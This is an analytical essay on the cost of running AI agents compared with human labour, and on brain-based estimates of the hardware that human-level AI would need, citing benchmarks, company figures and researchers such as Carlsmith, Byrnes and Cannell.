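A GPU that costs $10.85 an hour and generates 3,600 tokens per second produces a million tokens for $0.84. With no minimum speed for each user, the same GPU generates 9,400 tokens per second and the cost falls to $0.32. If the GPU is idle half the time, both costs double. Higher speeds for each user can raise the cost much more. In the GLM-5 test, raising each user's speed about tenfold made each token about 30 times as expensive.

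Customers of the leading AI companies pay much more than the cost of renting the hardware. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The output price is 48 times the $0.84 calculated for DeepSeek R1. Fable may be a much larger model, and its price also has to cover research, training, idle hardware and any profit. Anthropic doesn't publish the breakdown.

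As an example, suppose an AI agent has to fix a fault in a large program. It reads some files, changes the code, runs a test, reads the result and tries again. At each step the model receives the whole history of the job as input, so it reads far more than it writes. If the agent takes 40 steps, with an average of 100,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output, the job uses 4 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens:

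4 × $8 + 0.2 × $40 = $40

Providers usually charge less for input they have already processed, so the bill would probably be lower. Running the same number of tokens through DeepSeek R1 on rented B300s would cost at most about $3.50, even if reading a token cost as much as writing one.

Token prices are a poor guide to the cost of a task because models differ in how many tokens they use. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable 5.2 at about 5 per cent of the estimated cost per task. OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum effort setting and Astra at a setting called "xhigh", so part of the difference comes from these settings.

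Neither price includes failures. If a $40 job succeeds half the time, each success costs $80. The industry analysts Signal65 measure the cost per correct task directly and put it at $2.46 for Claude Fable 5.1 on their office-style jobs. Hardware benchmarks can't supply this figure by themselves, because they measure how many agents the hardware can serve and at what price. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* distinguishes these benchmarks from tests of whether an agent completes its task.

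### The break-even point

Someone also has to check the work. Let m be the cost of the machine's attempt, k the cost of checking it, p the probability that it succeeds and H the cost of having a person do the task. If a person redoes every failure from scratch, the expected cost of trying the machine first is

m + k + (1 − p)H

Without the machine, the task costs H. The machine is therefore cheaper when

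p > (m + k) / H

The table applies this to an easy task and a hard one, each of which would take a person three hours. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, values skilled machine-learning work at $150 an hour, so H is $450. The success rates come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's agents complete the jobs its researchers give them. The checking times are assumptions, and the machine's cost is the $40 from the example.

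| | Easy: monitoring a training run | Hard: writing code that serves models |
|---|---|---|
| Machine cost, m | $40 | $40 |
| Checking cost, k | $50 (20 minutes) | $225 (90 minutes) |
| Human cost, H | $450 | $450 |
| Success rate needed to break even | 20% | 59% |
| Actual success rate, p | 79% | 25% |
| Expected cost | $185 | $603 |

Using the agent saves $265 on the easy task and loses $153 on the hard one. Even if tokens were free, the agent would have to succeed more than 50 per cent of the time to save money on the hard task, because checking its work costs half as much as doing the task. The price of a GPU-hour has no effect on that threshold.

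Real work departs from the formula in several ways. A failed attempt may still be useful, and fixing it may take one hour instead of three. On the other hand, a checker may miss a mistake. If checking catches a fraction c of the failures, and each one it misses costs D, the expected cost becomes

m + k + (1 − p)(cH + (1 − c)D)

Suppose a missed mistake in the easy task costs $10,000. If checkers catch 90 per cent of failures, the expected cost rises from $185 to $385, and the agent is still cheaper. If they catch 80 per cent, it rises to $586, and the person is cheaper. (People make expensive mistakes too, which a full comparison would add to H.)

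Errors also accumulate when one step depends on another. Signal65 found that a model completing 98.6 per cent of single jobs finishes only about 90 per cent of five-step IT workflows. Even at the single-job rate, 10,000 jobs a month leave about 140 failures, and finding all of them means checking nearly every job.

### How often agents succeed

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives a model many software tasks, fits a curve to its success rate against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours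 on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

At the time horizon, p is 0.5 by definition, so the machine is cheaper if its attempt and the checking together cost less than half as much as a person doing the task. If the person would take 27 hours at $150 an hour, half the cost is $2,025, which pays for a great many tokens and several hours of checking.

METR's tasks differ most from ordinary work in how they are checked. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score all of them automatically, that none requires working with other agents, and that few penalise mistakes or limit resources. METR acknowledges these differences. They don't undermine the trend, but automatic scoring makes k close to zero, and k is much higher when a manager has to read a long report to find out whether it is right. Time horizons are also much shorter if the model has to succeed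 80 per cent of the time.

The Remote Labor Index uses human judges instead. It gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design, video, audio and data analysis, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The judges compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index came out in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for each of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

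Those scores are values of p in the break-even formula. For a project that costs $200 from a freelancer, a client could spend up to $5 on the agent and the checking in October 2025 and still break even, and can spend up to $83 now. The $5 would have paid for almost no checking, but $83 pays for a fairly careful review. Nearly three projects in five still fail, so a client who wants reliable work needs a freelancer available.

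For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65 per cent of the marks on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those models' successors and four others, and none met the standard for an employee.

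A mark of 65 per cent does not mean a 65 per cent chance of success, because every piece of work could be about two-thirds right and none good enough to use. In that case p is zero by the strict definition, and the value of the work depends on the cost of repairing it. A chart with the wrong labels takes minutes to fix, but a research plan built on a mistaken idea may be worse than having no plan at all.

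### What agents cost compared with people

METR's July study directly compared the costs of agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two frequent contributors, whose answers implied that each further 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400. It then ran agents on the same problem, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026, and plotted their improvement against their spending on tokens and experiments. METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget beyond which people achieve more than the agent for the same money.

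The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and for the first few thousand dollars they were better value than people. METR suggests that agents find some kinds of improvement easily and others hardly at all. If so, running an agent a second time mostly finds the same improvements, and being able to retry cheaply helps less than one might expect.

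Experiments on GPUs accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its set-up was inefficient and a better one would be much cheaper, but doubts this would change the horizons much, because the agents' progress had levelled off. The estimate for people rests on two interviews and a language model's guesses, so it could be far off. METR also didn't measure people working with agents, which is how most companies use them.

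OpenAI's figures describe that kind of mixed work. The median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, up from $1,500 in September, and the 90th percentile reached $23,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds that this growth began before September. At $150 an hour, a person's eight-hour day costs $1,200, half the list price of the median researcher's daily AI use. OpenAI pays less than list price because it runs its own models. For $2,400, an outside company could rent nine B300s for 24 hours.

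Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) adds that each researcher's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. If that figure and the $2,400 describe the same typical researcher, and a working day lasts eight hours, an hour of an agent's time costs about $53 at list prices. That is slightly more than an hour of the average American employee's time and over 250 times the 20 cents calculated for one user's share of a B300. The estimate is rough because, if the 5.7 is an average, heavy users may have raised it. Still, agents doing long jobs with the best models clearly cost far more than a share of one GPU's rent.

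An agent-hour can be worth $53 if the agent gets through more work in the hour than a person would, or if it works while the researcher does something else. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. The company warns that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. By the break-even formula, at a 46 per cent success rate, the agent and the checking can together cost up to $207 on a $450 task. If the agent costs $40, the remaining $167 pays for 67 minutes of checking.

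Some tasks need more checking than that. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. But when OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they would rather work with the newest internal model or with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, 27 chose the newest model. The choice was hypothetical and they didn't have to pay for either option, so the poll shows how much they value the model but not whether it is worth its cost.

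### Why token prices fell while rents rose

Token prices fell by nearly 60 per cent between May and November 2026, while rents for the GPUs that produce them rose. Both can happen if each GPU produces more tokens per hour. Observer reports that rents for B300s have risen by more than 60 per cent since the chip came out. Suppose a seller pays 60 per cent more for each GPU-hour and receives 60 per cent less for each token. To keep the same margin, it needs four times as many tokens from every GPU-hour (1.6 / 0.4).

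Newer hardware supplies part of the increase. A Rubin writes 1.7 times as many DeepSeek R1 tokens per second as a B300. Software adds more, even on old chips. Patel and Nishball (2025) found in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that improvements to NVIDIA's software during 2024 cut the cost of training a model the size of GPT-3 from 72 to 54 cents per million tokens, using the same H100s at a constant $1.42 per GPU-hour. Better software speeds up writing as well as training. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

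Companies can also sell smaller models that do nearly as well. OpenAI reports that its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a percentage point of Astra on a coding test at about a fifth of the cost per task. If the 60 per cent fall is in the average price of all tokens sold, customers who switch to cheaper models lower that average even if no company cuts its prices.

The cost of reaching a fixed score falls faster than the price of a token. Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimated that this cost falls about 13-fold a year. The fall was far steeper on one test of PhD-level science, where scoring 75 per cent cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. Earlier estimates also vary widely with the test chosen. Epoch AI gave a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a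 year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of only 3.2-fold a year for a set of competition mathematics problems.

Rents rose because demand for AI grew faster than capacity. If demand were fixed, more efficient GPUs would lower rents, because fewer of them could meet it. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that between April and November, the average business user's weekly requests to its large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold, compared with 1.4-fold for requests of all kinds. After a 60 per cent price cut, customers spend more in total if they use over 2.5 times as many tokens. These figures are for requests, not tokens, but agents use far more tokens per request than chatbots do, so total spending has probably risen.

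### Will cheap GPU-hours displace human labour?

The argument that AI will displace workers starts from these prices. AI already costs less than a person for tasks that it does reliably and that are cheap to check. The cost of a given level of ability falls about 13-fold a year, while wages don't. The range of tasks that models can do also grows every few months. Employers who can buy the same work for less will eventually do so, and competition will force reluctant ones to follow. Only hardware limits how many copies of a model can run, so AI could replace many workers at once.

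A 50-megawatt cluster runs about 24,000 B300s, and at 54 users each they could serve up to 1.3 million people with DeepSeek R1. That figure assumes short conversations, though it is sometimes treated as a number of digital workers. An agent on a long job needs much more memory for its KV cache, and it may use several streams of text at once. Artificial Analysis has built a benchmark that replays recorded work by coding agents and counts how many agents a system can support per megawatt at an acceptable speed.

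One reply is that rents will rise with the value of the work. If each of a B300's 54 users replaced an employee who costs $46 an hour, the GPU would do nearly $2,500 worth of work an hour, and companies would bid far more than $10.85 to rent one. The low rent is evidence that, in most uses, one user's share of a GPU does not yet do as much work in an hour as an employee. It isn't proof, because rent reflects the least valuable use that still gets a GPU, and the best uses may be worth many times more.

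If rents rose, GPUs would go to the most valuable work first, and people would keep the cheaper work for longer. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. Higher rents would protect some jobs better than others. In the easy task above, the agent's cost would have to rise more than sevenfold, from $40 to over $305, before a person became cheaper. High rents also encourage companies to build more GPUs, since a B300 costs its owner only $3 to $5 an hour. Rents can therefore delay displacement while hardware is scarce, but not indefinitely.

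Checking is a more lasting obstacle because its cost depends on wages. When tokens get 13 times cheaper, m falls from $40 to about $3, but 90 minutes of an expert's time still costs $225. Cheaper AI lowers the cost of checking only if it also reduces the time needed, for instance by writing tests that a person can trust or by becoming reliable enough that spot checks suffice. Software already has such tests, which helps explain why agents have spread fastest there.

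Before they save anything, companies also have to give agents access to files and systems, rewrite procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If that costs $100,000, a company has to do the easy task about 377 times, saving $265 each time, to cover it. A large company might do that in a week, but a small one might never get there. New companies can avoid part of the expense by designing their work around agents from the start.

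Even an agent that can do every task in a job may not replace the person who does it. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho gave agents parts of his job, including moving an article from Google Docs to Substack. The agent copied some of the article and got stuck on the footnotes. Ho expected agents to manage all the tasks within a few years but did not expect to be out of work by then. A job also includes choosing which tasks to do, and people who can delegate the routine ones often take on more. OpenAI's researchers use agents much more than they used to and still decide what to work on. The effect on employment depends on whether a company uses the time saved to do more work or to employ fewer people, and the price of a GPU-hour does not determine that choice.

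## Does enough hardware mean human-level AI?

A GPU-hour can replace an hour of someone's work only if the GPU runs software that can do the work. Some researchers argue that hardware is no longer the obstacle, and that one GPU could run an AI as capable as a person. Their argument has four premises:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system, so some finite amount of hardware is enough for human-level intelligence.
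2. We can estimate how much hardware that is by studying the brain.
3. One GPU, or a few, has that much of every resource that matters.
4. People can find and train software that uses the hardware well enough.

The resources include computing speed, memory and memory bandwidth, but most estimates based on the brain cover only computing speed, measured in FLOP/s.

### What the brain proves

Few people in this debate deny that a finite amount of hardware is enough for human-level intelligence. A human brain can do physics with about 1.4 kilograms of tissue and 20 watts of power. Applying this to computers assumes that they can reproduce whatever in the brain's activity matters for thinking. Someone who believes that thought depends on living chemistry could object, but computers can simulate chemistry too, so the question becomes how much hardware the simulation would need.

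A more practical difficulty is that people mean different things by "human-level". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks one GPU would probably be enough, means an AI that can do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should include physical work, the largest part of the economy. By that definition any GPU would also need a robot, so the argument about hardware is best read as about mental work.

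### Four ways to estimate the brain's speed

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith looked for a computing speed that would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for the funder Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in the area is made of steel. The planner can work out how many bricks would be enough to replace the steel, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

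The mechanistic method adds up the signals that brain cells send each other. Carlsmith takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. A simple model needs 1 FLOP to work out the effect of each spike, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case synapses do something more complicated:

10¹³–10¹⁵ spikes/s × 1–100 FLOP = 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Working out whether each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same total range. Carlsmith expects learning to fit within that range too, though with much less confidence. He expects slower chemical signals to add little.

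The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10⁹ calculations per second would match the retina, assuming that it only detects edges and motion. The whole brain is 1,000 to a million times bigger, depending on whether we compare weight, neurons, synapses or energy use. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, and neural networks that predict its real output need around 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computing as he estimated.

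Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computing power from the visual cortex. An image-recognition network uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten pictures a second that people can recognise. If fully matching human vision would take 100 times as much, and the task uses 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls those inputs "very made-up" and also gives a wider range.

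The limit method uses physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules:

20 W / (3 × 10⁻²¹ J) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits erased per second

If each arithmetic step erases 8 bits, the brain's energy use could support about 10²¹ FLOP/s. This is not a strict ceiling, because a computer can in theory compute a lot while erasing very few bits. In practice the brain probably does far less. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) records Wolpert's view that such estimates are much too high, because a neuron uses elaborate machinery just to send one bit along an axon.

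The communication method infers computing speed from how fast data moves around the brain. Carlsmith reports two attempts but endorses neither. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought the brain's internal communication seemed no better than that of a V100, an NVIDIA GPU that does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. AI Impacts multiplied its count of the brain's synaptic events by 500 to 600 FLOP/s each, the ratio it found in large supercomputers.

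| Method | Basis | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between cells | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Retina, Moravec's figure | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Functional | Retina, neural-network models | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Functional | Visual cortex | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | 20 watts, 8-bit arithmetic | at most about 10²¹ |
| Communication | Comparison with a V100 | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication | Synaptic events | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

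Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method and concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software. Carlsmith puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent. NVIDIA rates an H100 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and users typically get 20 to 70 per cent of that speed, so one to five H100s would be fast enough on the central estimate. The uncertainty in the estimate is much larger than this variation in H100 performance, because the mechanistic range runs from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or from a hundredth of an H100's rated speed to 100 times it. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low figures.

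### A million times more, or ten times less

Tim Dettmers estimated in 2015 that the brain does about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's figure. His estimate treats each neuron as a small image-recognition network. Branches of a neuron's dendrites can produce their own spikes, so the neuron processes its inputs before it fires. Dettmers represents a granule cell, the most common neuron in the cerebellum, by a filter of 3 × 4 × 5 numbers, for three branches on each of four dendrites over five time steps. A Purkinje cell gets a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5 and about 100,000 inputs. Dettmers called the total a lower bound because it leaves out protein signalling, gene regulation and non-neuronal cells.

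This works out to about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, roughly 10,000 times the most that Carlsmith allows. The two estimates differ in how much of a neuron's detail they treat as important. Byrnes argues for ignoring most of it by comparing neurons to transistors. A physically accurate model of one transistor has dozens of adjustable settings, but anyone reproducing a computer chip's calculations can treat the transistor as a switch. Neurons may be similar, but nobody has shown that they are.

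Even if Dettmers's model of a neuron is right, it gives a lower bound on the computation needed to imitate neurons, and intelligence might not require imitating them. Dettmers calls this objection "rather arrogant" because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to make the brain efficient, and the brain's high energy use created strong pressure to do so. Dettmers adds that the claim that better algorithms exist has little practical value because nobody can disprove it.

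We can at least test this one task at a time. A network with under 50 million parameters plays chess far better than any person, though even a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Evolution never selected people for chess, so it's not very surprising that a much smaller network can beat them. But it never selected them for physics or programming either, and those tasks matter most here. Chess is still weak evidence about them because its rules are so simple.

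Byrnes arrives at a lower figure than Carlsmith. In January 2023 Byrnes gave a 75 per cent chance that a gaming PC with a single NVIDIA RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed, about three years after people learned how to build one. Byrnes counts 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses per second, at 1 FLOP each. Programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for the GPU, without imitating neurons, and Byrnes guesses that this would reduce the computation needed by another factor of perhaps 100. Similarly, a laptop multiplies two numbers much faster than it can simulate the circuits of a pocket calculator multiplying them. 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is therefore a generous allowance, and the RTX 4090 comes close to it at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

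The factor of 100 is a guess that Byrnes doesn't try to justify, though the headline figure doesn't depend on it. At the time, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a much higher median estimate: human-level AI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after it was first demonstrated.

### Memory may run out first

Carlsmith's estimates rest on the large assumption that the computer has all the memory it needs and can read it quickly enough. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, storing its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so his program had to work out the wiring again at every step.

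The engineer Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that a single GPU from 2021 is fast enough to run a brain-sized network but has less than a thousandth of the memory required. Running even one copy of the network would therefore take about 1,000 GPUs. Those GPUs could run about 1,000 copies at once, because each time they read the synapse strengths from memory, they can use them for a whole batch of copies. This averages about one GPU per copy.

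Byrnes replies that an AI needs to store what a person knows, not a number for every synapse. He supposes that a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a language model, and that this would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold around 10 GB. Storing 100 bits per second for 25 years gives the same total. An RTX 4090 can read 10 GB from its memory 100 times a second, which Byrnes thinks is probably fast enough for human-speed thought.

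Much like the psychologist Thomas Landauer, Byrnes attributes the surplus of synapses to the processing they do. The visual cortex, for instance, has to learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, with different synapses for each. A GPU can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. This explanation works well for vision, but the visual areas make up only about 18 per cent of the cortex, and Byrnes has no equally neat explanation for the rest.

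In June 2024 Byrnes made two corrections. The first came after a reader pointed to Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books might compress to 3 GB, but Peek also memorised phone books, which compress badly, so Byrnes raised the limit from 10 GB to 100 GB. The second was that a learner may need much more space than its finished knowledge takes up, to keep track of many possible ideas until evidence favours one.

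Byrnes kept the 75 per cent, but the first correction matters more than that suggests, because 100 GB would not fit in an RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory. It would fit on a Rubin, which has 288 GB.

Cannell also objects that compact storage requires more computing. A compressed model has to use most of its numbers at every step, while a brain uses only the few synapses that matter at that moment. GPUs are built to work the way the compressed model does, and Cannell estimates that running 10¹⁴ synapses would take the memory bandwidth of about 100 RTX 4090s. In reply, Byrnes compares the brain with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. If one step of GPT-3 is like one thought lasting 0.3 seconds, GPT-3 uses about a tenth of the computing that the brain's language areas would, even though it is more compressed. That assumption is the weak point, because one step of GPT-3 produces a single token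 and we don't know how much thought that equals.

The table shows how many H100s it would take to meet each requirement. The bandwidth estimate assumes that the GPU reads one byte for each spike that reaches a synapse.

| Requirement | Amount | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, Carlsmith's central estimate | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 at rated speed |
| Bandwidth, 10¹³–10¹⁴ spikes per second | 10–100 TB/s | 3–30 |
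| Memory, strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses | 62.5 TB | 780 |
| Memory, Byrnes's first limit | 10 GB | less than 1 |
| Memory, Byrnes's revised limit | 100 GB | 2 |

It is therefore plausible that one or a few GPUs are fast enough for human-level AI, but doubtful that they have enough memory. They would have enough if an AI can do without most of what the synapses store. People remember far less than 100 GB in memory tests, which suggests that it can, but those tests don't measure skills such as recognising a face in bad light.

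### Does it matter how efficient the brain is?

Cannell mainly argues that the brain is close to the best that physics allows for a machine of its size and power. A GPU has to fetch its weights from memory about 3 centimetres away, while each synapse stores its own weight. By Cannell's figures, moving 10¹⁵ bits that far takes 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second for a brain-sized network would take 300 kilowatts. The brain sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, and these are about 10,000 times fewer than its synapse strengths.

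Others dispute this. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after every spike. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* also argues that Cannell's energy analysis is flawed.

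The dispute matters for how much better computers can get. If the brain is near the limit, hardware that matches it will have little room to improve, and AI would be less likely to far surpass humans soon after reaching human level. The dispute matters much less for whether today's hardware is enough, because 300 kilowatts costs $30 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than the $46 an average American employee costs. By Cannell's estimate, sharing the readings among 1,000 copies cuts the power to about 1 kilowatt each, or 10 cents an hour.

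### Finding the software

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, is confident that a good enough designer could build a human-level mind with fewer operations per second than the brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a quick act of perception can take at most about 100 steps in sequence, and the brain has to do almost everything in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one with the same total number of operations, but the reverse is often impossible.

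Yudkowsky's essay, written as an imaginary dialogue with earlier forecasters, argues against the next step, which is to use the date when computers match the brain to predict when human-level AI will arrive. The arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. We can graph only the first. The brain uses 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. We see that this is silly because we know how differently brains and chips use electricity. Yudkowsky argues that they also use computation differently, and that we would find predictions based on computing power just as silly if we understood that difference equally well.

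One reply is that evolution is a blind process, so engineers with the same amount of computing should manage at least as well. Yudkowsky answers that, by this reasoning, computers should already have matched the vision and agility of spiders. That was a fair point in 2021 and still partly holds for robots. Brain comparisons still give a rough idea of how much computing is enough for human-level AI, but they fail as predictions of when it will arrive.

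Forecasts of AI based on the brain's computing power have proved unreliable. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, combined estimates of that power with estimates of how much training an AI would need. *Biological Anchors* gives the resulting forecast as a 10 per cent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, although Cotra was right that making models bigger would keep improving them. Earlier brain-based forecasts, such as the date of about 2010 in Moravec's 1988 book, were too early.

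### Training takes far more than running

The argument so far covers only running a trained AI, and training one takes far more computing. An image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites uses 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

People seem to learn with much less computation. Byrnes points out that raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, those 20 years come to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than it takes to train the 8-billion-parameter language model in the earlier example. A thousand H100s could train that model in about three weeks. Cannell estimates that 1,000 GPUs could train a brain-sized model in about a month for $1 million, "if we only knew the remaining secrets of the brain".

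That condition is hard to meet because nobody knows the brain's learning method, and evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain. Yudkowsky recalls someone who added up all the computing done by every brain in our evolutionary history and got more than 10⁴⁰ operations. He dismisses that figure too, since engineers don't search for designs the way evolution does. The amount of training an AI needs could be anywhere in this enormous range, depending on how good the method is.

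In "Foom & Doom", two posts from 2025, Byrnes predicts that human-level AI will come from a new and much better type of algorithm, closer to the brain's, and not from language models. It would need so little hardware and further research that a small group could go from unimpressive results to superintelligence very quickly. The prediction follows reasonably well from Byrnes's other estimates, but it relies on an algorithm that nobody has yet described. Byrnes's list of ways to be wrong starts with the possibility that researchers miss one of the brain's important tricks and make up for it with more hardware.

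Dettmers expects the opposite, that hardware will hold AI back. In the 2025 essay, Dettmers argues that arithmetic keeps getting cheaper while moving data does not, that GPUs stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018, and that companies had one or two years left in which bigger models would bring affordable gains. Some price data supports the point about cost. A Rubin writes 1.7 times as much text per second as a B300 when running DeepSeek R1, but Morgan Stanley's estimates put a Rubin rack at nearly twice the price. (Another estimate for the B300 rack is much higher, and a surge in memory prices accounts for part of the increase.)

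However, AI's progress has not stalled. METR's time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026. Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's research on low-level GPU software, replies to the hardware argument that current software leaves most of the chips' power unused, according to a summary in the company's *Research POV* (2025). Together AI sells AI computing, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the B200 tests support it. In those tests, conventional software reached only a twelfth of the speed that memory bandwidth allowed for a single user.

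### A forecast from 1998

Moravec made a more precise forecast in a 1998 article, "When will computer hardware match the human brain?". He estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁴ instructions per second by multiplying the retina's 10⁹ calculations per second by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's. For memory, he assumed 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each, or 100 TB. He predicted that cheap machines would have this much computing power and memory in the 2020s, and expected capable AI to follow because "computer power is the pacing factor for AI" (quoted in Carlsmith).

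Graphics cards reached roughly the speed Moravec predicted on time, but they have far too little memory. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, launched in 2022 for about $1,600, comes within 20 per cent of his figure for speed if we count one FLOP as one instruction. Its 24 GB of memory is about 4,000 times too small. Even at 2015 prices, 100 TB of disk space cost only about $3,000, but a disk is far too slow to keep the processor supplied with data.

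Hardware was not the only pacing factor. In 2020, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer did 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 4,000 times Moravec's requirement, and had about 5,000 TB of memory, 50 times the requirement, but nobody had the software to make it intelligent. Even so, Moravec's decade now looks like a good guess, because AI became able to do a great deal of skilled mental work in the 2020s, and cheap computing was a large part of the reason. But this happened in data centres full of GPUs, running models trained on more text than anyone could read.

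### What the systems of 2026 add

Today's models are in the position that Cannell described, with more than enough speed and not enough memory. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter. Writing 100 tokens a second takes

2 × 104 billion × 100 ≈ 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

or 2 per cent of an H100's rated speed. Yet its weights would fill the memory of twenty H100s. If a model of this type became as good as a person at all mental work without growing, its speed would be near the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and it would still not fit on one GPU. No model is there yet. Even Claude Fable 5.2 matched a human professional on only 41 per cent of freelance projects.

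The most impressive results come from large numbers of agents working together. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026), which adds up to about 880,000 hours, or 100 years, of work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

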